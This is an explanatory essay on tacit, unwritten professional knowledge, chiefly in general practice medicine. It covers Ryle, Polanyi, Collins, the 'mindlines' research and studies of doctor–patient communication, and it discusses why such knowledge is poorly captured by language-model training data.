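# What skilled professionals do but never write down, and how it gets lost in AI training data

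## Unwritten professional practice and the data that trains AI models

Unwritten practice is what competent professionals regularly do at work that their guidelines, explanations and records do not state. Much of it rests on tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words, or have never had to. Newcomers mostly learn it by working beside people who already have it. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on recorded text, worked examples, judgements and written standards, so a model can learn little about a habit that leaves no trace in this material.

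### A consultation

Suppose a general practitioner sees a man of 61 whose blood pressure has been too high at three visits. A professional body's written guideline for such cases gives a diuretic, a drug that makes the body pass more water, as the first choice and lists some alternatives. The doctor explains the drug and begins to type the prescription. The man pauses briefly before saying "fine". She stops typing and waits, then asks how he feels about taking it. He tells her that he drives a city bus and sometimes can't reach a toilet for three hours. She prescribes another drug from the list and asks him to come back in a month.

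The guideline would contain the blood-pressure threshold, the diuretic and the alternatives, and might well advise considering the patient's preferences. It would not mention the late "fine" or the need to stop typing on hearing one. The medical note would contain the readings, the drug the doctor finally chose and the follow-up date. On a quiet day she might add "bus driver, diuretic impractical", but with nine people in the waiting room she probably would not. A later reader would then find an ordinary prescription and no sign that the plan had changed.

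A transcript does better, since it would contain her question and his answer word for word. But a plain transcript leaves out silences, and even one with timings would show only a two-second gap. It would not record what she saw in his face, or why she stopped at this gap rather than any other in ten minutes of talk. All three documents together would still leave out the moment that changed the course of the consultation.

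### Knowing how and knowing that

Longer documents may not fix this. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic reason for doubt in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he argued against what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing facts about it. If that view were right, the doctor's competence would consist of facts, and a long enough guideline could hold them all.

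Ryle answered with a regress argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out several versions of it. Suppose that acting intelligently always requires first considering a proposition, such as a rule. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly, because they may think of the right rule for the case or a useless one. Doing it intelligently would therefore require an earlier act of considering, which would require another before it, so nobody could ever begin. Since people do act intelligently, at least some of the intelligence must lie in the action itself.

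He made a related point with a story adapted from Lewis Carroll. A student understands an argument's premises and conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise, that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts this too and still does not see it, and more premises of the same sort do not help. People who write guidelines are in much the same position as the teacher. "Consider the patient's preferences" is useful to a doctor who can tell when a preference is relevant, but a second sentence explaining when preferences are relevant would only help a reader who already had that ability.

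Some philosophers reject the regress argument. Carl Ginet observed that people often act on knowledge without considering anything, as when someone leaving a room automatically turns the knob and pushes the door. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that only intentional actions draw on know-how, so a clown who tumbles on purpose uses it, while a clumsy person who trips does not. If a person can consider a proposition unintentionally, the regress stops. On their view, know-how is a kind of factual knowledge, but the person must grasp the fact in a distinctively practical way. They need that qualification because a learner could watch a swimmer, hear from the instructor "that is a way in which you could swim too", believe it, and still drown. Critics complain that the "practical way" is obscure, or that it reintroduces know-how under another name.

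The dispute is still open, but even if Stanley and Williamson are right, more sentences would not have been enough for the learner. It is therefore useful to distinguish know-what, the conclusions an expert can state, such as "avoid diuretics for this bus driver", from know-how, the skill and routines the expert uses to reach them.

### Why experts cannot always tell

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, tried to explain why know-how is so hard to describe. His best-known line, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), but *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) had already made the case for it. He distinguished paying attention to a thing from relying on it. A batsman pays attention to the ball while relying on the bat, and if he looks at the bat he misses the stroke. People know the details they rely on only through the whole they form.

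Recognising a face works like this, and Polanyi put medical diagnosis in the same class. Textbooks list the symptoms of a disease, but students learn to recognise it at the bedside, with a teacher. People also read moods in faces, though they can identify the signs only vaguely. The doctor who took a delayed "fine" as reluctance was presumably doing the same.

Experts can also be wrong about what they rely on. Polanyi cited an experiment in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but when the psychologists asked them which ones these were, they named the wrong ones.

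Still, the experimenters knew which syllables they were, and people who quote the slogan tend to overlook this limit on it. Polanyi granted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill even though the performer cannot. He denied only that such studies are ever complete, because a pupil who has learned the separate acts must still discover how to combine them. His argument therefore gives a reason not to rely on the expert's own account, but it does not put tacit knowledge beyond the reach of an outside observer.

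### The laser that nobody could build from papers

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied physicists who were trying to build the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. By the summer of 1971 he had found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and by then much had been published. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or staff transfers.

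Visits often failed too, because the people with working lasers did not fully understand them. One team passed on the equations for the shape of its electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not overcome the difficulties. Another laboratory, however, got its laser to work with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

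It is tempting to read this as proof that nobody could have written the knowledge down. Collins did not claim so much, and some of his evidence points the other way. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. A later article in an instruments journal gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, so the early papers could evidently have included a good deal more. (The first thing one laboratory did with that article was to telephone its authors and check that the tolerances were really correct.)

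Decades later, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins admitted that his earlier writings had confused three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", such as when someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is what bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. The rider cannot describe it, though science in principle could. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, such as knowledge of what counts as acceptable, and Collins sees no way to make it explicit with current science. The three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person trying to learn.

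The laser builders are the best-known case of tacit knowledge, but Collins later said that much of what they had to learn in person was relational, meaning that somebody could have written it down and did not. He finds relational knowledge less interesting in theory than other kinds, but Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, concentrates on it because it shows how unclear the line between tacit and explicit is. Anyone who collects training data has a more practical reason to concentrate on it, because people could supply this knowledge if someone got them to.

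### Three reasons for silence

Sometimes professionals cannot explain how they do something. The doctor probably could not describe the signs she read in her patient's face. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, compares such abilities to speaking one's native language, which people do acceptably without knowing how.

Very often, a practice goes unwritten because nobody saw a need to state it. Doctors who write for other doctors do not explain that one waits for an answer after asking a question. An expert may not realise that a newcomer needs to be told something, and the newcomer does not know what to ask. The expert may also be unaware that a habit matters, and a visitor may copy it without either of them noticing. Collins's example is the measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after someone sets it vibrating. For about twenty years, a Moscow group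 reported values that no Western laboratory could match. A Glasgow team matched them in June 1999, after a visit to Moscow, two visits from a Russian colleague and months of failure in between.

Sometimes people also have a reason to withhold what they know. The laser builders wanted to keep their lead. A doctor may avoid writing "did not follow guideline" in a note because it could look bad to an auditor or a lawyer, and the patient may read it too.

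Gaps in a document look the same whatever their cause, but different causes need different remedies. An interviewer who knows the field can recover much of what nobody needed to say. But someone with a motive for silence may give that interviewer only the official version, and someone in the position of Polanyi's shock subjects may give a sincere but mistaken answer. What experts can explain also changes over time, as Collins points out, because they come to recognise much of what they once did without realising it as their field matures.

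### Skills and norms

Unwritten practice also includes both skills and norms, which are easy to confuse. A skill is an ability, such as noticing that a patient is reluctant. A norm is something colleagues expect of one another, for example that a doctor who notices reluctance will ask about it before prescribing. People can have the skill without sharing the norm. A good salesman notices a customer hesitate before saying "fine" just as quickly as a doctor would, but takes it as a cue to close the deal.

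In Collins's account of collective knowledge, the group decides what counts as a right move. A martial artist could win a bout by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but it would not be a right move. Similarly, he argues that a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how much a loaf can vary and still be acceptable. Clinicians share a large stock of mostly tacit rules, which the researchers John Gabbay and Andrée le May call mindlines.

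This difference affects what can be learned from data. A failure of skill tends to show up in results, as when the man does not take his tablets and his blood pressure stays high, but a breach of a norm may have no visible result. If the bus driver had happened to tolerate the diuretic, the record of a doctor who never asked would look as good as that of one who did.

### How developers train a language model

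Models are trained in stages, and people contribute something different at each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two models released in September 2026 lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. People contribute to this stage through whatever they wrote for other readers. This includes guidelines and textbooks, but novels and patients' forum posts may contain more about pauses and second thoughts. Anthropic's web crawler does not enter pages that require a password or a login, so confidential medical notes would have to enter the training data some other way.

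Pretraining produces a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, describes as having "knowledge without behavior". Developers then usually train it on demonstration data, which are examples of people doing the task. A doctor hired for this work writes a good answer to a patient's question, and the model learns to produce similar answers. The data include her finished answer but not her drafts, and usually not her reasons. Researchers disagree over whether a model can acquire tacit knowledge from enough such examples.

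Training on preferences requires less of people, because a rater only has to pick the better of two answers. Developers commonly use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores new answers, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. Anthropic hires workers through outside platforms to make these choices, as well as for safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Raters don't have to explain their choices, which is an advantage for capturing unwritten practice. A doctor can prefer an answer that includes a question about how the patient feels without being able to say why, but only if one of the two answers includes that question.

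When a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding, developers often skip preferences and reward correct answers. Most of a consultation cannot be checked this way. For open-ended work, developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of written criteria for grading an answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a language model judges the answer on each criterion and the system combines the results into a single reward. People supply the criteria, so this stage depends most directly on what experts can and will put into words.

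Developers also train models to write rubrics. For *AdvancedIF* (2025), researchers collected thousands of rubrics from human experts and trained a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on them. They then compared the model's criteria with those that experts had written for other prompts, using the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's criteria that the experts had also written with the share of the experts' criteria that the model also wrote. Training raised the score from 0.639 to 0.790 out of 1, a clear improvement at reproducing what experts write. But if the model had written a criterion that experts apply every day but had left out of their rubrics, it would have counted as an error.

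Preferences, checkable answers and rubrics share another limit when developers use them for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards its own higher-scoring attempts. According to *What Broke & Why*, reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". If a model never asks the bus driver how he feels about the plan, no rubric can reward it for asking. The model must learn the behaviour earlier, either from pretraining text or from a demonstration in which someone thought to include it.

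## How clinicians use guidelines in daily work

The doctor who stopped typing is fictional. To see how real doctors use guidelines, John Gabbay, a professor of public health, and Andrée le May, a nursing researcher, watched them work. Asking the doctors would have helped only up to a point, because people are often wrong about what they rely on.

### Two years of watching

Gabbay and le May (2004), in *Evidence based guidelines or collectively constructed “mindlines?”*, chose two highly regarded general practices, so what they saw is hard to blame on bad doctors. They did most of the work at a practice they call Lawndale, in the rural south of England, whose patients were fairly elderly and middle class. On and off over two years, they observed nine doctors, three nurses and a phlebotomist, who takes blood samples. They sat in on ten GP consulting sessions, six rounds of home visits, four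 nurses' clinics and many meetings and coffee breaks. After a consultation, they usually asked the clinician to explain what he or she had done. They also held formal interviews and read the practice's guidelines and protocols. They then checked that their emerging account also held at a practice they call Urbchester, in a northern inner city, which had many students, immigrants and unemployed patients.

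Gabbay and le May never saw a clinician answer a question by looking up the research, judging its quality and applying it to the patient, as advocates of evidence-based medicine envisage. They also never saw anyone read one of the many guidelines available, except when a clinician pointed to a laminated one on the wall to explain something to a patient or to the researchers. The GPs could open several expert systems on their computers, but most estimated that they did so less than once a week, and then probably to download something for a patient.

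Guidelines did reach these clinicians by slower routes. When a new guideline came in the post and looked authoritative, one partner would leaf through it to reassure himself that he didn't have to change anything major in his practice. If he did, he talked to his colleagues before deciding what to do. The nurses turned to a guideline when a problem was unfamiliar and rarely went back to it once they knew the procedure.

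Two practices are a small sample. Gabbay and le May knew of others where doctors looked things up more, and of some where colleagues hardly spoke to each other. The researchers relied mainly on written notes and recorded few conversations. The fieldwork is also more than twenty years old, and looking something up in front of a patient is probably easier now. The observers' presence is unlikely to have produced the result, though, because a doctor who knows that a professor is watching has more reason to open a guideline.

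The researchers observed whether clinicians consulted guidelines, not whether clinicians' decisions agreed with the guidelines. A doctor who never opens a guideline may still follow it exactly, having learned its contents years ago.

### Where mindlines come from

Instead of written guidelines, the clinicians used mindlines, which Gabbay and le May define as "collectively reinforced, internalised tacit guidelines". Clinicians begin to form mindlines in training and keep adjusting them based on their own cases, brief reading, patients, drug company representatives and, above all, colleagues. Some said that these rules were "stored in my head", but that they could share and test them in discussion. Gabbay and le May think mindlines are more complex than the mental shortcuts psychologists had already described doctors using, because mindlines depend more on dealings with colleagues and leave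 more room for the individual case.

One Lawndale doctor drafted the practice's protocol for heart failure. She worked largely from local hospital guidelines written by a team under a respected cardiologist, and assumed that he had "drawn upon all the evidence". She added material from two published guidelines and her own current practice. Her colleagues argued about whether the draft was workable, how it fitted their patients and routines, whether the computer system would help or hinder, and whether it might raise the practice's income as well as the quality of care. They rarely questioned the science. Some had assumed that she had used the national framework for heart disease, and were unconcerned to learn that she had not. After talking a protocol through like this, the clinicians often did not need the computer prompts that went with it.

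Research does find its way into mindlines, but several people pass it along on trust, and a clinician may be unable to say which part came from where. The practice would keep the finished protocol on file, but probably not a record of the argument in which the doctors said how the protocol fitted their patients.

Gabbay and le May collected data at their main site for another five years and added studies of medical students and hospital doctors. Their 2011 book, *Practice-based Evidence for Healthcare*, describes how clinicians transform new evidence in conversation with colleagues and patients before absorbing it. They also counted dozens of roles that a GP fills, often several at once. Besides treating the patient, a GP may be managing a budget, protecting public health or keeping up a professional reputation. Gabbay and le May argued that no guideline could cover every consideration these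 roles bring to a single decision. They warned that colleagues can also share an ill-founded mindline uncritically.

### What other researchers made of the idea

Wieringa and Greenhalgh (2015), in *10 years of mindlines*, found 340 publications that used the word "mindlines" or cited the original study. At least 195 of them cited the study without using the word. Wieringa and Greenhalgh sorted most of the 340 by how they used the idea: 133 mentioned it without explaining or developing it, 76 used it to explain what clinicians do in practice, 57 built theory on it, and 28 looked for ways to spread better mindlines.

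People who write guidelines showed little interest in mindlines. Wieringa and Greenhalgh found only seven papers with comments from guideline writers, one of which called mindlines "anachronistic". Another, from the Canadian Thoracic Society, concluded that guidelines should contain information that is easy to understand and pass on. Wieringa and Greenhalgh consider this naive, because it treats a mindline as a collection of simple facts.

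Citations measure how popular an idea is, and the two reviewers plainly favor this one. Their review is most useful for separating two claims that people often conflate. Later research has largely confirmed that doctors rarely consult written guidelines when making decisions. There is less evidence that shared tacit rules guide them instead, because many of the 76 papers on practice used "mindlines" to mean little more than asking a colleague. Some papers came closer to describing such rules. One study of prescribing found that GPs worked from personal lists of drugs, built up from experience, specialist advice and conversations with colleagues and the practice pharmacist. But very few researchers have tried to write down the mindlines on a given subject, as anyone collecting them for training data would need to do.

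### Doctors talking among themselves online

If mindlines form in conversation between colleagues, doctors' online forums should be a good place to find them in writing. Wieringa, Engebretsen and colleagues (2018), in *How Knowledge Is Constructed and Exchanged in Virtual Communities of Physicians*, studied three such forums: a British Facebook group, a network run by Dutch GPs' professional bodies and a Norwegian network. They read more than 1,400 posts from 2013 to 2015 that mentioned cholesterol or statins, the drugs that lower it.

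The British doctors wrote over 1,300 of these posts, and only 50 contained the word "guideline" or "guidelines". In 46 of their 76 discussions, nobody mentioned guidelines, guidance, evidence, a study or NICE, the body that produces national guidelines in England. The Dutch GPs referred to guidelines much more often, in 18 of 56 posts. They have a national guideline from their own professional body, with almost no competing ones. British and Norwegian doctors often wrote "the guidelines" without saying which ones. How much doctors talk about a guideline may therefore depend partly on who produced it.

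Most of the British discussions began with a patient, but few of these patients were typical. Of 44 such cases, 16 concerned familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited condition that affects 0.2% of the population. The doctors described the patients in terse lists of test results and risk factors, and rarely mentioned their circumstances or wishes. Members often wrote what they would do without giving a reason. One doctor added to a case he had posted, "If it was me, I'd want a statin".

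Forums like these contain much that guidelines leave out, but people post about what puzzles them. A doctor has no reason to ask 2,900 colleagues about a routine case, so routine practice mostly goes unwritten here too. About 150 members wrote all the British posts, and the researchers did not observe whether members practised the way they described. The British and Dutch networks admitted only approved members, so a web crawler that stops at a login page would have collected nothing from them.

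### Why a guideline cannot settle its own application

Ryle's regress suggests a limit to how much of this discussion better guidelines could replace, although defenders of guidelines could argue that better ones would make all of it unnecessary. General practice has many examples of that limit.

Guidelines often deal with one disease at a time, while many patients have several. Pather and Mash (2019), in *Family physicians’ experience and understanding of evidence-based practice and guideline implementation*, give this as one reason why evidence is harder to apply in primary care than elsewhere. Another is that patients arrive with illnesses that do not yet fit a diagnosis. A doctor on the Norwegian network complained about nursing-home patients over 90 taking a high-dose statin and 15 other medicines. The doctor wrote that each medicine, considered separately, was "certainly correct according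 to guidelines". Checking each prescription against its guideline would not show whether the combination was a mistake.

Officials in Scotland listed in advance the reasons that practices could give for leaving a patient out of their quality figures. *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* reproduces these reasons, which include an allergy, a drug the patient has not tolerated, and "particular circumstances, for example, terminal illness, extreme frailty". Someone still has to decide which patients are extremely frail, and the words "for example" show that the list is incomplete.

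Some patients won't go along with the plan. For *Why general practitioners do not implement evidence*, Freeman and Sweeney (2002) brought together 19 GPs in south-west England, in three groups, and asked them to present cases in which they had knowingly not followed the evidence. One patient had refused warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and so strokes, saying "My brother died on warfarin, I am not taking rat poison". Another GP hesitated to change a man's medication because the man was so anxious about changes that each one meant four or five extra visits. Freeman and Sweeney described the evidence as a poor fit for the patient's life.

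Guideline panels label some recommendations "conditional" when they consider them weak, for example because there is too little research. In *Why all clinical guideline recommendations are 'Conditional'*, Wyer, Gabbay and Suh (2024) argue that strong recommendations are conditional too, because a clinician always has to fit them to a particular patient, the place and the resources available there. In the three writers' view, this changes the recommendation as well as the clinician's behaviour. They also estimate that it takes 8 to 11 years to get from planning a decisive trial to publishing a recommendation based on it, and practice may have changed by then. Gabbay co-wrote the paper, so it develops the mindlines argument rather than independently supporting it.

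The anthropologist Lucy Suchman had made the general point in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), based on her observations of people struggling with a photocopier at Xerox. She argued that a plan is one of the resources people draw on while they act, whereas the designers of the copier's help system had assumed that people act by carrying out a plan. Her example was a canoeist who may well study the rapids from above and plan a route, but once in the water has to respond to the current with whatever skill he or she has. The plan is still worth making because it puts the canoeist in a good position to begin. A guideline can help a GP in much the same way, by narrowing dozens of drugs to three or four before the patient speaks.

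Safety researchers such as Erik Hollnagel draw a similar contrast between work as imagined and work as done. Managers and people who write procedures imagine how the work will go. The people who do it face interruptions, missing equipment and conflicting demands, and they adjust as they go. Hollnagel argues that these adjustments are why work usually goes well, and also why it sometimes goes badly. The contrast explains why departures from procedure are normal, but it is no reason to think that any particular departure is wise.

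### The case that departures are poor care

Even if all of this is true, most departures from guidelines could happen because doctors forget the guideline, do not know it or do not get round to following it. The best-known evidence for that view comes from the United States.

In *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States*, McGlynn, Asch and colleagues (2003) telephoned adults in 12 metropolitan areas and obtained two years of medical records for 6,712 of them. They compared this care with 439 quality indicators. Staff physicians had drawn the indicators from national guidelines and research, and expert panels had rated their validity. Patients received 54.9% of the recommended care, ranging from 78.7% for cataracts to 10.5% for alcohol dependence. Failure to give recommended care (46.3%) was much more common than giving care that was not recommended and potentially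 harmful (11.3%).

Aspirin reduces the risk of dying after a heart attack, but only 61% of the heart attack patients who were suitable for it received it. That figure already excludes patients for whom aspirin was unsuitable, so good judgement is unlikely to explain why all of the other 39% went without it.

One weakness of the study is that it relied mainly on records. Only 15% of elderly participants had a flu vaccination recorded in any of their charts, but 85% said they had received one. McGlynn and colleagues used interview answers to correct for some of this, and estimated that a different method might have raised their scores by as much as 10 percentage points. Even then, about a third of recommended care would have been missing. Records may also understate some kinds of care more than others. Counselling and education scored lowest, at 18.3%, compared with 68.6% for medication. Doctors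 may have neglected to give advice, which takes time, but advice is probably also what they are least likely to write down, and these figures cannot separate the two explanations.

Clinicians sometimes depart from guidelines because they are mistaken about what the guidelines say, rather than because they are using tacit judgement to make an exception. *Patient and physician related factors of adherence to evidence based guidelines*, a study of diabetes and heart disease, reports that treatment departed from the guidelines in about 15% of the cases it covered. In 72% of those, a physician wrongly believed that the guidelines did not recommend the drug.

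Freeman and Sweeney's GPs knew the evidence, and some of their reasons for departing from it were good. One was reluctant to give warfarin to a woman of 88 who drank and kept falling, since the drug makes bleeding more dangerous. Other reasons are harder to defend. Experience had taught two doctors opposite lessons about warfarin. One avoided it after losing a patient as a junior in hospital, while the other, who remembered a grandfather's death, prescribed it with "no hesitation at all". Freeman and Sweeney left open whether departures like these are a strength or a weakness of personal doctoring.

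Physicians often cite their own experience as a reason for departing from guidelines. In *Management of chronic spontaneous urticaria*, an international survey about a form of chronic hives, 44% of the 339 physicians who did not follow a guideline, or deviated from the one they followed, said they relied more on their own clinical experience. About 30% thought the guidelines oversimplified the disease, and only 3% said that following them had worked out badly for them.

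A whole profession can share a harmful mindline. Researchers in Tanzania who studied why clinicians diagnosed malaria far too often identified three shared beliefs: that malaria was easier to diagnose than the alternatives, that it was a more acceptable diagnosis, and that missing it was indefensible. Clinicians already held these beliefs in training and kept them throughout their careers. Wieringa and Greenhalgh count this among the few studies that describe the actual mindlines on a subject. A model trained on these clinicians' decisions would learn to overdiagnose malaria too.

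Drug companies can also shape mindlines. Gabbay and le May's clinicians were very sceptical of what drug representatives told them, but admitted that it could still influence them. The study did not measure how much, though its findings suggest how the influence could spread. Once the group had decided to trust a colleague on a subject, its members no longer questioned that colleague's sources, so a representative might need to persuade only one respected partner. Written guidelines may be open to industry influence too. The Norwegian doctor who complained about the nursing-home prescriptions also said that industry sponsors the people who write guidelines.

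### Telling a justified departure from a lapse

The Tanzanian case shows that a habit can be common in a profession and still be wrong. Some other test is necessary.

A clinician must know a recommendation to depart from it deliberately. German legal advice rests partly on this. *Implementation of study results in guidelines and adherence to guidelines* recommends that physicians write down their reasons for any intentional departure, so that they can prove they did not act out of ignorance. A departure counts as a treatment error only if the guideline represents the current standard and nothing in the individual case justified departing from it. Lawyers cannot determine this from the guideline alone and have to ask medical experts about the case.

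A doctor's reason for departing from a guideline should also be specific to the patient, such as an allergy or a bus route without toilets. "I go by my own experience" would apply equally well to any other patient, so a doctor who gives this reason is disagreeing with the guideline itself. The doctor may be right, but needs better evidence than one bad experience on a hospital ward.

Doctors can influence whether a patient refuses treatment, even though refusal looks like the clearest reason for departing from a guideline. Freeman and Sweeney found that doctors called warfarin "rat poison" when they thought it unsuitable, and described pills as keeping the heart young when they wanted the patient to agree. If a patient refused after hearing warfarin described that way, the record would probably show only that the patient declined. To judge whether the refusal justified departing from the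 guideline, a reader would need to know what the doctor had said first.

It also matters when doctors are asked why they departed from good practice. In *Deliberate departures from good general practice*, Veldhuis, Wigersma and Okkes had Dutch GPs fill in a form after each consultation. The GPs rated how far they had departed from their own norms of good practice, from "not at all" to "strongly", and gave their motives. Such a form records the reason while the doctor still remembers it well, but it misses lapses the doctor hasn't noticed. Groups of doctors who see their figures months later tend to attribute the cause to other people. In *Audit and group feedback in nursing home physician groups*, they mostly pointed to trainees, stand-in doctors on night shifts and specialists who had recommended something different. These explanations may have been true, but they also spared the doctors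 blame.

Patient outcomes give limited help in judging whether a doctor was right to depart from a guideline. A single patient may do well after a careless decision or badly after a careful one. Comparisons of large numbers of patients can also mislead, because doctors depart from guidelines more readily for people who are frail or have several illnesses, and these people would do worse on average whatever the doctor did.

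Most quality schemes collect too little information to apply any of these tests. The Scottish list put allergy, frailty and intolerance of a drug under one code, "unsuitable", and if a patient's record contained several reasons, the figures counted only the first. Some schemes penalise departing from a guideline, whatever the reason. In Wieringa and colleagues' study, some of a Dutch GP's patients had stopped taking one statin because of side effects. Restarting them on another inexpensive statin lowered the practice's score, because the insurer's indicator accepted only the first drug.

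*Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care* explains that leaving exceptions out of the calculation does not solve this. Suppose a hospital treats 8 of 10 heart-attack patients properly, including one with an allergy from whom a doctor rightly withheld aspirin. If auditors exclude that patient, the hospital's score falls from 80% (8 of 10) to 78% (7 of 9) because a doctor spotted an exception. Wyer and colleagues add that a guideline may have considerably influenced a decision even when an audit finds no sign of adherence. Scoring an AI model by how often it follows guidelines has the same problems.

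Suppose one doctor gives a bus driver the second-choice drug because a diuretic would be impractical for a driver, while a colleague gives the same drug to everyone because a sales representative once praised it. An auditor comparing their records can tell the two doctors apart only if the first one noted her reason, which she may not have time to do with nine people in the waiting room.

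## Checking in, hesitating and changing course

An observer in the room could have told those two doctors apart without reading any note, because only one of them would have asked the driver about his day. Researchers have spent hundreds of hours in consulting rooms and operating theatres, or watching recordings made there, and have described in detail how professionals check in with patients, hesitate when something looks wrong, and change a plan partway through. Textbooks already recommend some of this behaviour, but doctors seldom follow the advice.

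### Asking what else the patient came for

*The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, a review of research on how doctors and patients talk, reports that patients have an average of three concerns per primary care visit. An opening such as "What can I do for you today?" often draws out only one, so textbooks on medical interviewing tell doctors to ask, "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?"

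John Heritage, a sociologist in Los Angeles, works in conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk. He suspected that the word "any" made "anything else?" a less effective question for doctors to ask. English speakers mostly use "any" in negative sentences ("I don't have any pain") and "some" in positive ones ("I have some pain"), so a patient may hear "anything else?" as a hint that the doctor expects a no.

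Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, tested this with 20 family doctors in Los Angeles County and a Pennsylvania town, and 224 patients who had come about an acute condition. Each doctor first saw four patients in the usual way. The researchers then randomly assigned the doctors to ask either the textbook question or the same question worded with "something else", and filmed about seven more visits with each. Patients had listed their concerns before the visit, so the researchers could see which ones the doctor never dealt with.

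*Changing one word in a question from the doctor can dramatically reduce*, a summary by the US agency that funded the study, reports that in the ordinary visits, 37% of patients with several concerns had at least one nontrivial concern that the doctor did not address. Doctors had asked fewer than 5% of these patients whether there was more. When doctors did ask, 90% of patients with more than one concern said yes to "something else", compared with 53% for "anything else". The "something" question eliminated 78% of unmet concerns without making visits longer. Heritage and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the "anything" visits from the ordinary ones, but the study had too few doctors for this to prove that the textbook question is useless.

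The choice between "any" and "some" made no apparent difference in a similar trial that Leydon, Stuart and colleagues ran with 21 GPs and 320 patients in southern England, reported in *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*. There was little room for improvement, since only nine of the 252 patients who gave complete answers went home without raising everything they had planned to: four in the "some" group, two in the "any" group and three in the group whose GPs changed nothing. In about half of the ordinary consultations, patients brought up another problem, or said that they had a list, before the GP asked. These GPs had an interest in communication and most of their patients were highly literate about health, so other surgeries may do worse. The English trial also used a clumsier question, "Are there some other concerns that you'd like to discuss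 today?"

Leydon and colleagues suggest that the timing of the question may matter more than its wording. Left to themselves, the GPs in their study did ask about further concerns, but usually late in the consultation, when there is less time to deal with an answer. Even an early question can miss some concerns. In *How patients understand physicians' solicitations of additional concerns*, Robinson and Heritage (2016) concluded from 144 videotaped American visits that patients' answers tend to leave out problems a doctor has already diagnosed, which include much of chronic care. A patient who is worried about her diabetes might therefore answer no.

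This makes the question an odd example of unwritten practice, because textbooks recommended it but American doctors hardly ever asked it. The recommended wording may also have been the less effective one. A doctor who says "something else" probably could not explain what difference the word "something" makes, but researchers could at least test whether it makes one by video-recording visits and including a control group.

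### Talk to the patient that guides the team

Some of what clinicians say to a patient is also meant for somebody else. *The tacit order of teamwork* (Hindmarsh and Pilnick, 2002) analysed video of anaesthetic teams working in a British hospital before operations. The patient is awake for much of this time, so the team has to work on and around someone who is listening.

Some of the work needs exact timing. If a patient is likely to vomit, an assistant must press on a particular part of the neck from when the patient loses consciousness until the anaesthetist has secured the airway with a tube. In *Safe asleep?* (2005), Mort, Goodwin and colleagues cite Hindmarsh and Pilnick's recordings to explain how teams manage this. The anaesthetist and assistant both take their cues from remarks seemingly meant for the patient. For example, when the anaesthetist tells a woman that she will start to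 feel sleepy, this reassures her and also lets the assistant know that the drug is going in.

Someone reading a transcript would probably label that remark as reassurance and miss its other use. The words alone would not fully show how the team coordinates. In a later paper, *Knowing bodies at work*, Hindmarsh and Pilnick (2007) argue that team members also coordinate by reading one another's bodies from moment to moment. They had already observed that such skills were "distinctly absent" from the literature on health-care teams. Interviews would probably have missed these skills too, because experienced staff use them without mentioning them.

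### A duty that doctors rarely carried out

The duty to check whether a patient has understood, by contrast, is written down. In *Informed Decision Making in Outpatient Practice* (1999), Braddock, Edwards and colleagues drew up seven elements of a properly informed decision from the bioethics literature and professional consensus. One was that "the physician must check in with the patient", with questions such as "Are you with me so far?" For a minor decision, such as a routine blood test, the doctor only had to say what the test was for and invite the patient's view, but a new drug or an operation also required a check of understanding.

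They applied these standards to audiotapes of 1,057 visits to 59 primary care physicians and 65 surgeons in Colorado and Oregon. The visits contained 3,552 decisions, and somebody checked the patient's understanding in 54 of them, or 1.5%. Most of the 3,552 were minor and didn't call for a check. Of the 1,695 that did, the coders heard a check in 37, or about 2%. Even for the most complex decisions, such as whether to operate, the rate was only 7%.

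The tapes date from 1993, and practice may have improved since. The coders also agreed poorly about this element, with a kappa of only 0.28 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But even if they had missed three checks for every one they caught, checks would still have occurred in under 10% of the decisions that needed one.

A more serious problem is that a doctor can check in silently, by looking up and waiting for a nod, and an audiotape doesn't capture that. The coders also counted "Does that sound reasonable?" as asking about preferences, which doctors did in 21% of decisions. They would have counted asking the bus driver how he felt about taking the drug the same way. So these doctors checked in more often than the 1.5% suggests, though still in a minority of decisions.

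Braddock and colleagues included a model conversation about high blood pressure, in which the doctor warns that a water pill "might make you urinate a lot" and then asks what the patient would like to do. A doctor who followed that script might have learned about the bus route without noticing any pause before "fine". In this case, a written rule could partly make up for a doctor's lack of perceptiveness, if doctors followed it.

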